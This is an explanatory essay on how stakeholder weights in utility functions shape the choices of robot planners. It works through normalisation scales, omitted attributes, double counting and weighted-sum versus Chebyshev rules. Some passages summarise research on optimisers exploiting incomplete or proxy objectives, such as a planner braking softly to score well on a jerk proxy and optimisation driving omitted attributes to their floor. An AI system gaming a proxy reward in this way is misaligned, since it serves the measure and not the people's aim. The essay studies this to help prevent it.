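# Weights in utility functions: how stakeholders' priorities become the behaviour of autonomous systems, and why the result surprises them

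## How a planner turns weights into behaviour

An autonomous system usually serves several aims that conflict. A delivery robot should arrive soon, avoid collisions and keep out of private rooms. The software that allocates servers in a data centre should answer customers quickly and keep costs low. No single course of action is best for every aim, so someone has to decide how much of one aim the system may give up for another. Engineers commonly express that decision by giving each aim a numerical weight. A program called the planner then searches the possible courses of action for the one with the highest weighted total. The weights should reflect the priorities of the stakeholders, who may include the robot's operator, its owner and the person whose room it drives through.

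A planner calculates a system's behaviour from the weights, so the people who set the weights do not choose the behaviour themselves. In realistic systems, the calculation can cover hundreds of thousands of situations. In *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023) write that the effect of weights is often unclear to the people who supply them. In their example, the map is small enough that the whole calculation fits on half a page, but the outcome is still hard to guess.

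### Two routes across a small map

A robot has to get from location 1 to location 5. Three qualities of the trip matter: travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, which here means driving through places that people occupy. Each is an attribute, a measured quality of a plan that some stakeholder cares about. Engineers also call an attribute an objective.

Two routes lead to the goal. Route A runs through location 2, which is private, and location 3, which is semi-private. Its segments measure 1, 1 and 1.414, so its length is 3.414. Because the robot moves at a constant speed, length also serves as the measure of travel time. Obstacles partly block the segment between 2 and 3, which adds an expected collision cost of 1. A private location adds 2 to a route's intrusiveness and a semi-private one adds 1, so route A's intrusiveness is 3. Route B goes through location 4 instead and is longer,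 with a length of 4. Obstacles fully occlude its first segment, which adds an expected collision cost of 2. Route B disturbs nobody, so its intrusiveness is 0.

Route A is shorter and safer, while B is more discreet, so neither is better on every attribute. Both are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other plan is better on one attribute without being worse on another. A detour with B's length and obstacles that also crossed a semi-private corridor would fail this test, and no weights could put it ahead of B. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a taxi that costs 20 and takes 10 minutes and a train that costs 5 and takes 30. Two commuters can choose differently without either making a mistake. Pareto-optimality rules out the plans that fail the test, and the weights determine which of the remaining plans is chosen.

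It makes no sense to add raw distance to raw disturbance, so the planner first converts each value to a score, usually from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), using a function called a single-attribute utility. Wohlrab and colleagues use 1 − (cost / worst cost on the map), where the worst costs are 4 for time, 2 for collisions and 3 for intrusiveness. Route A scores 1 − 3.414/4 = 0.147 on time, 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 on collisions and 1 − 3/3 = 0 on intrusiveness. Route B scores 0 on time, 0 on collisions and 1 on intrusiveness.

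A weight is the number that multiplies a score in the total. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the total is a weighted sum, the commonest kind of utility function:

utility = (time weight × time score) + (collision weight × collision score) + (intrusiveness weight × intrusiveness score)

The planner computes this for each route and takes the larger result.

| Weights (time, collisions, intrusiveness) | Utility of route A | Utility of route B | Planner's choice |
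|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.147 | 0 | A |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.215 | 0.333 | B |

The top two rows are as expected: a planner that counts only time takes the short route, and one that counts only privacy stays out of the rooms. The bottom row is harder to predict. All three attributes count equally and route A is better on two of them, yet the planner does not choose it. Wohlrab and colleagues also discuss this row, and ask whether such a choice really meets the stakeholders' needs.

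The planner adds up the margins, regardless of how many attributes each route wins. Route A leads by 0.147 on time and 0.5 on collisions, about 0.65 in total, but route B leads by 1 on intrusiveness, so the planner chooses B. Time contributes so little because its scale starts at a cost of zero, which no route could reach. A different, equally defensible scale would make the robot take route A.

Because every score is 1 minus a share of the worst value, maximising the total score is the same as minimising a total penalty. Each unit of distance adds a quarter of the time weight to that penalty, each unit of collision adds half the collision weight, and each unit of intrusiveness adds a third of the intrusiveness weight. At equal weights, these amounts are 0.083, 0.167 and 0.111, so one unit of intrusiveness counts as much as 1.33 units of distance. Collisions aside, the robot will drive up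 to 2.67 extra units, two-thirds of the length of route B, to stay out of one private room. A stakeholder who says that all three things matter equally has agreed to that exchange rate, probably without being told what it is.

### From routes to policies

With two routes, a person can do the sums beforehand. Real tasks involve chance and many more choices, so planners usually work from a description called a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states of the system, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and the rewards or penalties along the way. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. For the robot, a state is a location together with a speed, and an action is a move to another location or a change of speed.

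Wohlrab's *Software-Enabled Solutions for Human-on-the-Loop Autonomous Systems* shows code for a robot of this kind in which one move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. If each attempt took one unit of time, the move would take 1/0.8 = 1.25 units on average. The costs in the weighted sum are averages of this sort, so a single trip can go much worse than the plan's score reflects.

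The planner returns a policy, which names an action for every state. One standard way to find the best policy is to calculate the value of each state, which is the immediate reward of the best action plus the average value of the states it may lead to. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out that this method depends on rewards that add up over time. Weighted sums fit it well because the planner can add the weighted rewards step by step as the robot moves. The same survey explains why a planner with several objectives needs weights, or something like them. Each policy has a list of values, one per objective, and often neither of two policies ranks above the other until some function turns each list into a single number. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from experience, the reward function combines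 the objectives into a single number at each step.

The number of policies grows very fast with the number of junctions. A map with thirty junctions and two exits at each has 2 to the power of 30 deterministic policies, which is over a billion. Wohlrab's slides use a map with about thirty numbered locations and weights of 0.8 for travel time and 0.1 each for safety and privacy. Anyone can see from these weights that speed comes first, but the planner has to compute which rooms the robot will enter as a result.

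### Where the practice comes from

The arithmetic comes from decision analysis, a discipline that helps people choose under uncertainty. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) is the manuscript of the book published in 1976 as *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Its preface presents the approach as an aid for "normally intelligent people" who want to think hard about real problems, not as a theory of perfectly rational beings.

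*Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, a survey from the same period by Keeney (1975), contains most of today's apparatus: attributes, single-attribute utilities scaled from 0 to 1, and "scaling constants" that serve as weights. The people in Keeney's examples knew their subject at first hand. One was the nurse who ordered blood for Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts and had to balance shortages against blood that went out of date. In another study, Yntema and Klem built utility functions for twenty US Air Force pilots who judged the safety of landings by cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers then had each pilot choose between forty pairs of situations and found that the choices matched those implied by the utility function satisfactorily. Keeney's procedure also called for varying the numbers to see how the ranking of the alternatives changed. Even with these checks,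 Keeney considered measuring preferences the weakest part of the method.

Computer scientists adopted the method when they began to build systems that run themselves. Around the turn of the century, IBM started an initiative on autonomic computing, the idea that computer systems should manage themselves from high-level goals. Researchers in the broader field now speak of self-adaptive systems, which *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes as systems that pursue their goals through change and uncertainty with little or no human help. One part of the system does the work, and another monitors it, analyses the options, uses the weights to plan a change, and carries the change out.

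*Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, a 2004 paper by Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues at IBM, compares utility functions with rules and performance goals. Rules of the form "in this situation, do that" require their author to know the system's low-level workings, a burden that autonomic computing was meant to remove. Performance goals require less knowledge, but they only divide outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, so they give a system no basis for improving on an acceptable state. On the small map, if the limits are 4 for travel time, 2 for collision cost and 3 for intrusiveness, both routes pass and the goals don't distinguish between them. If the limits for time and intrusiveness are tightened to 3.5 and 1, neither route passes. A utility function ranks all the feasible options, so the planner can always choose one.

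That advantage explains why the approach spread. Kephart and Das (2007), in *Achieving Self-Management via Utility Functions*, called utility functions "principled, practical, and general" and built them into two commercial products. Designers still use rules and limits alongside them. Among the later systems that Mahdavi Hezavehi reviews, one maximises a weighted sum of response time and cost on a set of servers, while another caps packet loss and delay in a sensor network and then minimises energy use.

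The IBM prototype also produced an early example of behaviour that an operator might not expect. Walsh and colleagues had three servers to divide between a simulated share-trading site and a long-running batch job. The trading site was worth nearly 1,000 units of utility when its responses were fast and almost nothing when they were slow, while the batch job was worth a few hundred at most. As demand on the trading site rose, it received more servers. Eventually demand rose so far that even three servers could not bring response times back into the useful range, and the program that divided the servers gave all three to the batch job until trading traffic fell. The researchers report this as the system working correctly, and by the stated utilities it was, because the servers could no longer help the trading site. An operator who had said only that trading matters far more than batch work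 might reasonably have called it a fault.

### Wrong weights and unforeseen results

Suppose a hospital manager gives the robot equal weights, then objects when it takes route B. The weights may misstate what the manager wants, perhaps because "equal" sounded fair. Or the weights may be right, and the manager never worked out what follows from them. Showing the manager both routes, with the length of each and its effect on patients' privacy, would help tell which. If the manager picks A, the weights need to change. A manager who picks B, agreeing that privacy is worth the longer drive, needs an explanation instead, because new weights would make the robot serve this manager worse.

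Keeney identifies the risk of misstatement as the weakest link, and Walsh and colleagues likewise closed by warning that people will often find it difficult to express their utility for the parts of a large system. Wohlrab and colleagues worry more about consequences that nobody foresaw. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) combine the two concerns, arguing that an engineer who writes a single reward function is both assuming what the decision makers prefer and guessing how behaviour will respond. The guess is hard even when the preference is clear. An operator who wants a power plant to double its average output cannot simply double the reward for output, because the relation between weights and results may not be linear.

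The two faults also make each other worse. Choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which Roijers and colleagues consider much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. For that reason, decision analysts normally lay out the alternatives before they ask about preferences. A planner that takes its weights first reverses this order, so the stakeholder cannot see what the weights will do and has little chance of noticing that they are wrong. Correct weights also do not stay correct. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that ethical preferences differ between people and shift with the situation, so a system has to keep eliciting and revising them while it runs.

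Some bad behaviour has nothing to do with weights. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that smashes a vase because swerving would have raised the risk of running into the family dog by half a percentage point. If the owner thinks that increase is too small to justify breaking the vase, the utility function is at fault. If the robot overestimated the risk, its model of the world is wrong, and changing the weights won't correct it.

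Designers can catch a bad weight, or an unwelcome consequence of a good one, at every stage between a stakeholder's wishes and a working system. They first choose the attributes and the scales that turn them into scores, then the rule that combines the scores, which need not be a weighted sum. It makes sense to ask people for weights only after these choices are made, and to merge the answers where several people have a say. Designers then find out what the weights do, either by trying some and watching the system or by mapping which weights produce which behaviour. The people who must approve the system then need to see its trade-offs in a form they can judge. Developers who train language models on several weighted rewards follow much the same sequence. Once a system is in use, someone has to keep the authority to change its weights.

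## Choosing the attributes and their scales

Suppose the hospital manager decides that speed matters four times as much as privacy and, ignoring collisions for now, sets the weights at 0.8 for time and 0.2 for intrusiveness. The robot still takes route B, the slower one. Route A's lead of 0.147 on the time scale is worth 0.8 × 0.147 = 0.117, while route B's lead of a full point on the intrusiveness scale is worth 0.2. The robot would take the faster route only if time had more than about 87% of the weight.

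The sum is correct, but it depends on where the designers put 0 and 1 on each scale. The two routes differ by only 0.586 of a unit on a time scale that covers four units of distance, but they are at opposite ends of the intrusiveness scale. The manager gave time a large weight and intrusiveness a small one, but the large weight multiplied a much smaller difference.

### Three scales for one map

Engineers call this conversion of costs into scores normalisation, and there are several ways to do it. A common alternative is to give the worst available route 0 and the best 1 for each attribute. Route A then scores 1 on time and collisions and 0 on intrusiveness, and route B scores the reverse.

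| Scale | A's lead on time | B's lead on intrusiveness | Choice at 80/20 | Choice at equal weights on all three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus cost divided by worst cost | 0.147 | 1 | B (0.2 to 0.117) | B (0.333 to 0.215) |
| Worst route 0, best route 1 | 1 | 1 | A (0.8 to 0.2) | A (0.667 to 0.333) |

The robot behaves differently between the rows even though the map and the weights are the same. With straight-line scales like these, the planner's choice depends only on each weight divided by the range its scale covers, so 80/20 doesn't determine how far the robot should drive until the designers have fixed the scales. At 80/20, the scale in the top row makes the robot drive up to 1 extra unit to avoid both occupied locations, while the worst-to-best scale makes it drive at most 0.146 of a unit. Route B is 0.586 units longer, so the robot takes it only with the top row's scale.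 To get the same behaviour from the worst-to-best scale, the manager would have to enter weights of roughly 37 for time and 63 for privacy.

Analysts in other fields have met the same problem. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that the ranking of options depends on the scoring scales even when the weights stay constant. Martin and Mazzotta, who compare ways of adding up the benefits of ecosystems, also caution that the result may depend on the scaling method.

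*What Impact do my Preferences Have?*, by Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson, uses a third scaling in OBJUST, a tool that lets people set a robot's priorities with sliders and see the resulting routes. OBJUST divides each cost by the lowest cost that any route achieves on that attribute, and the planner looks for the smallest weighted total. This works for time, where route A gets 1 and route B gets 4/3.414 = 1.172. For intrusiveness the lowest cost is 0, so the scale is undefined. The paper's example map avoids the problem because both of its routes disturb somebody. But the paper's cost rules give 0 to a public location and 0 to a clear path, so the problem would recur with any route that keeps to public hallways.

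A designer might patch the formula by adding a constant to every intrusiveness value, but the route then depends on the constant chosen. With 80/20 weights, the robot takes route B if the constant is 1 and route A if it is 10.

### A route nobody would take

A third route, C, winds around the back of the building. It takes 10 units of time and has an intrusiveness of 3. Route A is just as intrusive and almost three times as fast, so nobody who cares about these two attributes would pick C.

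With weights of 0.9 for time and 0.1 for intrusiveness, and without route C, the worst-cost scale gives A a total of 0.132 and B 0.1, so the robot takes A. Adding C raises the worst time from 4 to 10. A's time score rises to 0.659 and B's to 0.6, which shrinks A's lead in time score from 0.147 to 0.059. The totals are now 0.593 for A and 0.64 for B, so the robot switches to B.

The worst-to-best scale has the same defect: A beats B by 0.9 to 0.1 before C is added and loses by 0.90 to 0.92 afterwards. In both cases C stretches the time scale, so the difference between the two serious routes looks small.

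Because of this, adding a back corridor to a robot's map can make the robot stop using a route that has nothing to do with that corridor. If the robot can drive in circles, the map has no clear worst route, since any route could be made longer. The "worst" time is then the longest among the candidate routes the software happened to include.

### Fixed ranges or ranges from the options

Designers can prevent the reversal by fixing the ends of each scale before they look at the routes. Suppose the manager regards a trip of 3 units as excellent and one of 6 as unacceptable. On that scale, route A scores 0.862 on time and route B scores 0.667. Other routes don't affect these scores, so with 90/10 weights the robot takes A whether or not route C is available.

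Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, uses the example of a car buyer to argue for fixed ranges. Price has a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style have 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest gets 10 points for price and the most expensive gets 0, the $200 gap between them is worth 7 points in the total. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7 points, although it is worst or tied for worst on everything else. The most expensive, an Accord, is best on everything else and gets 3. Monat then bases the price scale on what the buyer would call excellent and terrible prices, which he supposes are $12,000 and $20,000. The three prices now score between 4.9 and 5.1. With fuel economy on a fixed scale too and the weights unchanged, the Accord wins by 5.5 to 4.9.

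Monat also tried both methods on 42 students and staff, using similar cars. With fixed ranges, everyone ranked the middle car above the Cavalier. When the ranges came from the options and each person set weights for those ranges, six people ranked the Cavalier higher. Monat counts those six rankings as errors, but someone who really wants to save $100 may prefer the Cavalier. Monat picked cases with nearly equal prices because option-based ranges were likely to do badly there. In a further test with electric guitars, where few people put much weight on price, the two methods gave almost the same answers.

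Repeated planning is a stronger reason to fix the ranges. A robot faces a new set of routes on every trip, and with option-based ranges its priorities change with the map. With 80/20 weights, it will drive at most 0.146 of a unit extra to avoid the two occupied locations here. On a larger map, where the shortest and longest routes differ by 36 units, the same weights would make it drive up to 9 extra units to avoid the same two locations, even though no manager asked for that change.

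There are also good arguments for taking ranges from the options. Such ranges refer to things people can inspect, and they use the whole scale to tell the options apart. *Decision-Focused Transformation of Additive Value Models to Improve Communication* notes that fixed ranges allow a broader view, which may help people discover new objectives and better alternatives, but that the actual options rarely fill them. A narrow range also makes it safer to assume that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the level of another. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* treats the gap between the best and worst option on each criterion as critical to weighting. That is sound if people adjust their weights to the gap, but in experiments they usually adjust too little.

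Fixed ranges also depend on who sets them. Monat's participants put the "terrible" price for an ordinary family car at anything from $22,000 to $60,000, and two people who disagree that much about the range mean very different things by the same weight on price. For a one-off choice among known options, either kind of range works as long as people know the range when they set the weights. For a planner that works on a new problem every hour, fixed ranges are the better default, and their end points need as much discussion as the weights.

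Even when the ends of a scale are fixed, the values assigned in between can change the decision. No instrument measures intrusiveness, so someone had to decide that a private location counts 2 and a semi-private one counts 1. Suppose the designers score intrusiveness on a fixed range from 0 to 10 and leave the time scale as it was. With the weights at 80/20, route B's lead on privacy is worth 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, less than A's 0.117 on time, and the robot takes A. If they rate a private location at 5 and a semi-private one at 2, B's lead is worth 0.14 and the robot takes B, although the three kinds of location are still in the same order. Abbas and Hupman, in *Scale dependence in weight and rate multicriteria decision methods*, simulate many decisions to study how rankings respond to order-preserving changes of this kind.

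### Attributes left out

An attribute that nobody lists has, in effect, a weight of zero. If the robot's designers forget intrusiveness, route A is better on both remaining attributes, so the robot will go through the private room whatever weights they choose.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine optimises an incomplete list of attributes harder and harder. In its model, a state of the world consists of several attributes, and a person's true utility increases with each of them. Having more of any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources, so not every combination is feasible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the machine a utility function that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine moves the world through feasible states towards the highest value of that function.

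If this process settles, every omitted attribute provably ends at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on a listed attribute and raise its score, so it could not yet have reached its best state.

Their example is a service that recommends content, whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If no value can fall below zero, the best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20, while a service that optimises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the researchers' simulations, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell for every pair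 of attributes they tried.

The paper's main theorem needs a further assumption, called compactness, because an attribute can reach its floor without disaster. Roughly, compactness means that for any level of utility the person might name, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or leaves utility below that level. Under this assumption, optimising any incomplete list of attributes, by any method, eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

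The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the result about floors but finds the compactness assumption both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floor itself can prevent the loss. In Neth's example, only happiness and beauty matter, and the machine maximises only happiness. If it starts with 2 of each, it ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total rises slightly from 4. If it starts with 3 of each, the total falls from 6. The assumption is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and optimisation can go wrong with those functions too.

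Neth proposes a condition that is easier to check against a real case. Some omitted attribute must be above its floor today, and any world in which it sat at its floor must be worse than today's. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its publication count. Its papers currently have some significance, and no number of papers without any would make up for losing it, so the department will eventually do worse than if it had never started counting. On the small map, the condition holds if the manager would rather have no deliveries than a robot that enters every private room. However, the theorem concerns the long run and does not establish when the harm begins.

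A machine with a complete list of attributes can still aim for an outcome people hate. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) assume that the machine's utility function includes every attribute people care about and has only the trade-offs wrong. They prove that, when the feasible outcomes are bounded, every Pareto-optimal outcome, including any that people hate, maximises some utility function that increases in every attribute. In their example, a restaurant manager tells a machine to take into account both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some trade-offs between the two lead it to serve as many meals as possible to completely dissatisfied customers. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't estimated how likely such a utility function is to arise.

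These results describe powerful optimisers, whereas a robot choosing between two routes has few ways to sacrifice what its designers left out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, if an agent's capabilities are limited enough, some imperfect reward function gives better results than acting without one. A better planner, a bigger map or the ability to open doors would give the robot more ways to sacrifice the missing attributes, so a list that was good enough before such an upgrade may not be afterwards.

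Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the machine from changing the omitted attributes. In their model this works, because every gain on the listed attributes is then a true gain. Neth objects that designers often omit an attribute because they cannot measure it, and an attribute they cannot measure is hard to hold constant.

### Counting twice and measuring the wrong thing

Adding attributes risks double counting. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. A crash that dents the car triggers both, so the dent counts twice.

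The same mistake changes the robot's route. On the worst-cost scale, equal weights on time, collisions and intrusiveness send the robot along route B. If the maintenance team asks for a fourth attribute, repair costs, which on this map rise in proportion to collisions, route A scores 0.5 on it and route B scores 0. With a weight of a quarter on each attribute, A now totals 0.287 and B totals 0.25, so the robot takes route A through the private room. Everyone still believes that all the attributes count equally, but half of the weight is now on collisions, because repair costs count them a second time.

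Deleting one of the two penalties isn't always right. In the car example, the collision penalty also covers injuries to people, and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting collisions into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car, then counting damage to the car only under repairs. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives an algorithm for removing such overlaps. Designers draw a graph of which measured quantities cause which others, assign each a measurement cost, and compute the lowest-cost set that accounts for all the quantities they care about. A cause can stand in for its effects, so the set need not contain both. The result depends on the accuracy of the graph, and two teams may well disagree about what causes what.

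Shi and Knox also discuss the gap between what people want and what a sensor can record. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for an aim. In one of their examples, the aim is to minimise collisions and the proxy is peak acceleration or jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. A crash produces a jolt, but so does an emergency stop, and a car that rolls gently into a cyclist may record a smaller jolt than one that brakes hard and misses. A planner scored only on this proxy can therefore do better by braking softly when hard braking is needed. Shi and Knox recommend using several proxies, so that a plan cannot do well on all of them without roughly achieving the aim.

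### Checks that expose each fault

Designers can find a scale problem by translating the weights back into physical units. They can tell the manager that the robot will drive up to one extra unit to avoid both occupied locations, and ask whether that is what the manager wants. If not, they change the ratio of weight to range until the trade-off is right. They can then add a useless route, such as C, and run the planner again. If the robot changes its choice among the other routes, the ranges depend on options that should not matter.

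In Shi and Knox's procedure, designers look for missing attributes by asking why each objective that people mention matters. "Avoid traffic" turns out to be about time, and "drive smoothly" about passengers' comfort, which may not be on the list. Designers can then present two plans that tie on every listed attribute. For example, two routes might take equally long and enter no private rooms, but one crosses a rattling metal floor beside a sleeping ward. If the manager cares which route the robot takes, the list is incomplete.

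Designers can detect double counting by changing one event, such as adding a single bump to a route, and noting which terms change when everything else stays the same. If both the collision term and the repair term change, someone has to specify which part of the damage each one covers. To test a proxy, designers can use a pair of cases that the proxy and the aim rank differently, like the hard stop and the gentle collision. Knox and colleagues generalise this test by taking two courses of events that people can easily rank and checking whether the utility function ranks them the same way. A wrong order proves that the function has a flaw, but it doesn't show how serious the flaw is unless people strongly prefer the option that the function ranks lower.

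A utility function can rank every pair of outcomes correctly and still lead a system to take far too much risk. Knox and colleagues therefore add a test with a gamble, which many published reward functions for self-driving cars have failed. The test compares a safe default with a risky action that may succeed or fail, and calculates the chance of success at which the two have equal expected utility. Suppose the robot gets 0 for staying parked, 1 for a delivery without a collision and −9 for a collision. These scores sensibly rank delivery best and collision worst, but the two options are equal when 0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−9), which gives p = 0.9. The planner would therefore send the robot out whenever it estimated the chance of a collision at less than one in ten. A manager who would tolerate only one collision in ten thousand trips would need a penalty of 9,999.

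## Choosing how the objectives are combined

Once designers have settled the attributes and their scales, they need a rule that combines the scores into one. So far the planner has added up weighted scores. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning methods do the same because it is simple. Adding weighted scores has a drawback, which three plans are enough to show.

Suppose the robot also works in a second building, where three routes lead to the pharmacy. None passes through an occupied room, so only speed and safety matter, each scored on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Route X is the fastest and most dangerous, with 1 for speed and 0 for safety, or (1, 0). Route Y is the reverse, (0, 1). Route Z scores (0.4, 0.4). Z is Pareto-optimal, since X is less safe and Y is slower. Many managers would pick Z because it avoids the worst score on either attribute.

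The planner will never pick Z. Because the weights sum to 1, Z's total is always 0.4. X's total equals the speed weight and Y's equals the safety weight, so one of them is always at least 0.5. A manager who raises the speed weight from 0.49 to 0.51 sees the robot switch from Y, the safest route, to X, the most dangerous one, and may well conclude that the building has no route in between.

### Why the compromise is out of reach

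Plotting the three routes with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis shows why no choice of weights selects Z. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The planner in effect slides this line outwards until it reaches the last route, which has the highest total. Z lies below the straight segment that joins X and Y, so a line of any slope passes Z before it reaches at least one of them.

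The plans that some such line touches last make up the convex hull, which you can picture as a string pulled tight around the points. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) gave a geometrical argument for the general rule that weighted sums reach all parts of the Pareto front only when the front is convex, meaning that it bulges outwards. Plans in a dent are out of reach. A compromise route at (0.6, 0.6), by contrast, would lie beyond the segment, so the planner would choose it for any speed weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

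Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But if the mixed site's yield is low enough to fall inside the convex hull, no pair of prices for the two minerals will make it the highest-earning site.

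A weighted sum has a constant exchange rate between attributes, so losing 0.1 of safety lowers the total by the same amount whether safety falls from 1 to 0.9 or from 0.1 to 0. People who prefer Z usually feel that a loss matters more near the bottom of the scale. Designers can represent this by rescaling the scores, but not by changing the weights. If they replace each score with its square root, Z scores 0.632 on both attributes while X and Y keep their ones and zeros, and at equal weights Z wins by 0.632 to 0.5. They can also keep the scores and change the rule that combines them.

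### Measuring the distance from an ideal

The best-known alternative carries the name of the mathematician Chebyshev, which many papers spell Tchebycheff. Designers choose an ideal point, usually the best imaginable score on every attribute, and the planner looks at how far each plan falls short of it:

penalty = the larger of (speed weight × speed shortfall) and (safety weight × safety shortfall)

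The planner picks the plan with the smallest penalty, which is the plan's largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. With an ideal of (1, 1) for speed and safety, X falls short by 1 on safety only, Y by 1 on speed only, and Z by 0.6 on both. At equal weights the penalties are 0.5 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.3 for Z, so the robot takes Z, as it does for any speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625.

A general guarantee underlies this result. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a learning method on the known lemma that a plan minimises the Chebyshev penalty for some weights exactly when it is weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan beats it on every attribute. The guarantee assumes that the planner finds the minimum. This is often infeasible with neural networks, so the method looks only for policies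 that no small adjustment would improve on all objectives at once.

The word "weakly" matters because the rule can tie a route with a better one. Suppose the building gains a fourth route at (0.4, 0.9), as fast as Z and much safer. At equal weights its penalty is 0.3, the same as Z's, because the rule counts only the larger shortfall, and for both routes that is the same shortfall in speed. The version that Roijers and colleagues give therefore adds a tiny multiple of the summed shortfalls, which breaks such ties in favour of the better route.

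The ideal point also affects the choice, although no plan reaches it. If an engineer sets the ideal speed at 2 because a newer robot could go twice as fast, X's larger weighted shortfall at equal weights is still 0.5, but Z's rises to 0.8 and Y's to 1, so the robot now takes X. Under a weighted sum, moving the ideal would not have changed the choice. Learning systems often have to estimate the ideal during training, and *GraphAllocBench* uses a moving estimate for this. The effect of the same weights can therefore change as training proceeds.

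A further surprise is that the scores for individual steps no longer add up to the score for the whole policy, as ordinary planning methods require. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the ideal is (3, 3) and a policy earns (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next. Its total equals the ideal, so its penalty should be zero, but a planner that scores each step separately and adds the results gets a penalty of 3.03.

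The best move can then depend on how the robot reached its present position. Suppose an even simpler rule counts only the lower of two totals, and a junction offers either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the robot arrives with (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which brings its lower total to 7. If it arrives with (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which makes its lower total 5 rather than 4. Someone watching both arrivals would see the robot choose differently at the same junction, although its weights had not changed.

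### Smooth versions, and what happened in tests

Systems that learn by small adjustments have another difficulty with Chebyshev's rule. At each moment only the worst objective counts, so only that objective guides the learning, and the guidance jumps whenever a different one becomes the worst. Researchers now often replace "the larger of" with a smooth approximation:

smooth penalty = μ × log(e^(speed penalty / μ) + e^(safety penalty / μ))

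The speed penalty is the speed weight times the speed shortfall, and the safety penalty is calculated the same way. The positive number μ sets the amount of smoothing. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, explain that the formula approaches Chebyshev's rule as μ shrinks towards zero and the weighted sum as μ grows.

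The smoothing setting, μ, affects which of the three routes the robot takes. With equal weights and μ at 0.1, Z's penalty is 0.369 against 0.501 for X and Y, so the robot takes Z. With μ at 1, Z's penalty is 0.993 against 0.974, so the robot no longer takes Z, and no other weights would make it do so at that setting. An engineer who increases the smoothing to make training more stable can therefore rule out the compromise route without changing any weights, and the stakeholders who supplied the weights would have no reason to hear about it.

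Murillo-González and colleagues use a controller that lowers μ as training proceeds and raises it temporarily when the objectives pull the policy in conflicting directions. They tested the method on a ground robot that had to search an area quickly while staying out of sight, and on quadrotors flying among moving obstacles. It found compromises that weighted sums could not reach. *GraphAllocBench* compares several rules on problems with strongly dented fronts and also finds that smooth Chebyshev gives the most robust results.

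An older form of the rule performs worse than its guarantee suggests. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on Deep-Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the number of steps to reach it. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a dented front. They trained a separate agent for each of eleven weight settings, in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results over ten trials.

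| Method | Solutions found, of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. The Chebyshev method also found one compromise between them. Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and learns many solutions in one run, found all but one. Hypervolume, the usual measure, is how much of the space of outcomes the solutions cover. The weighted sum reaches 97% of the true hypervolume, so a team that checks only this measure would hardly notice that all eight compromises are missing.

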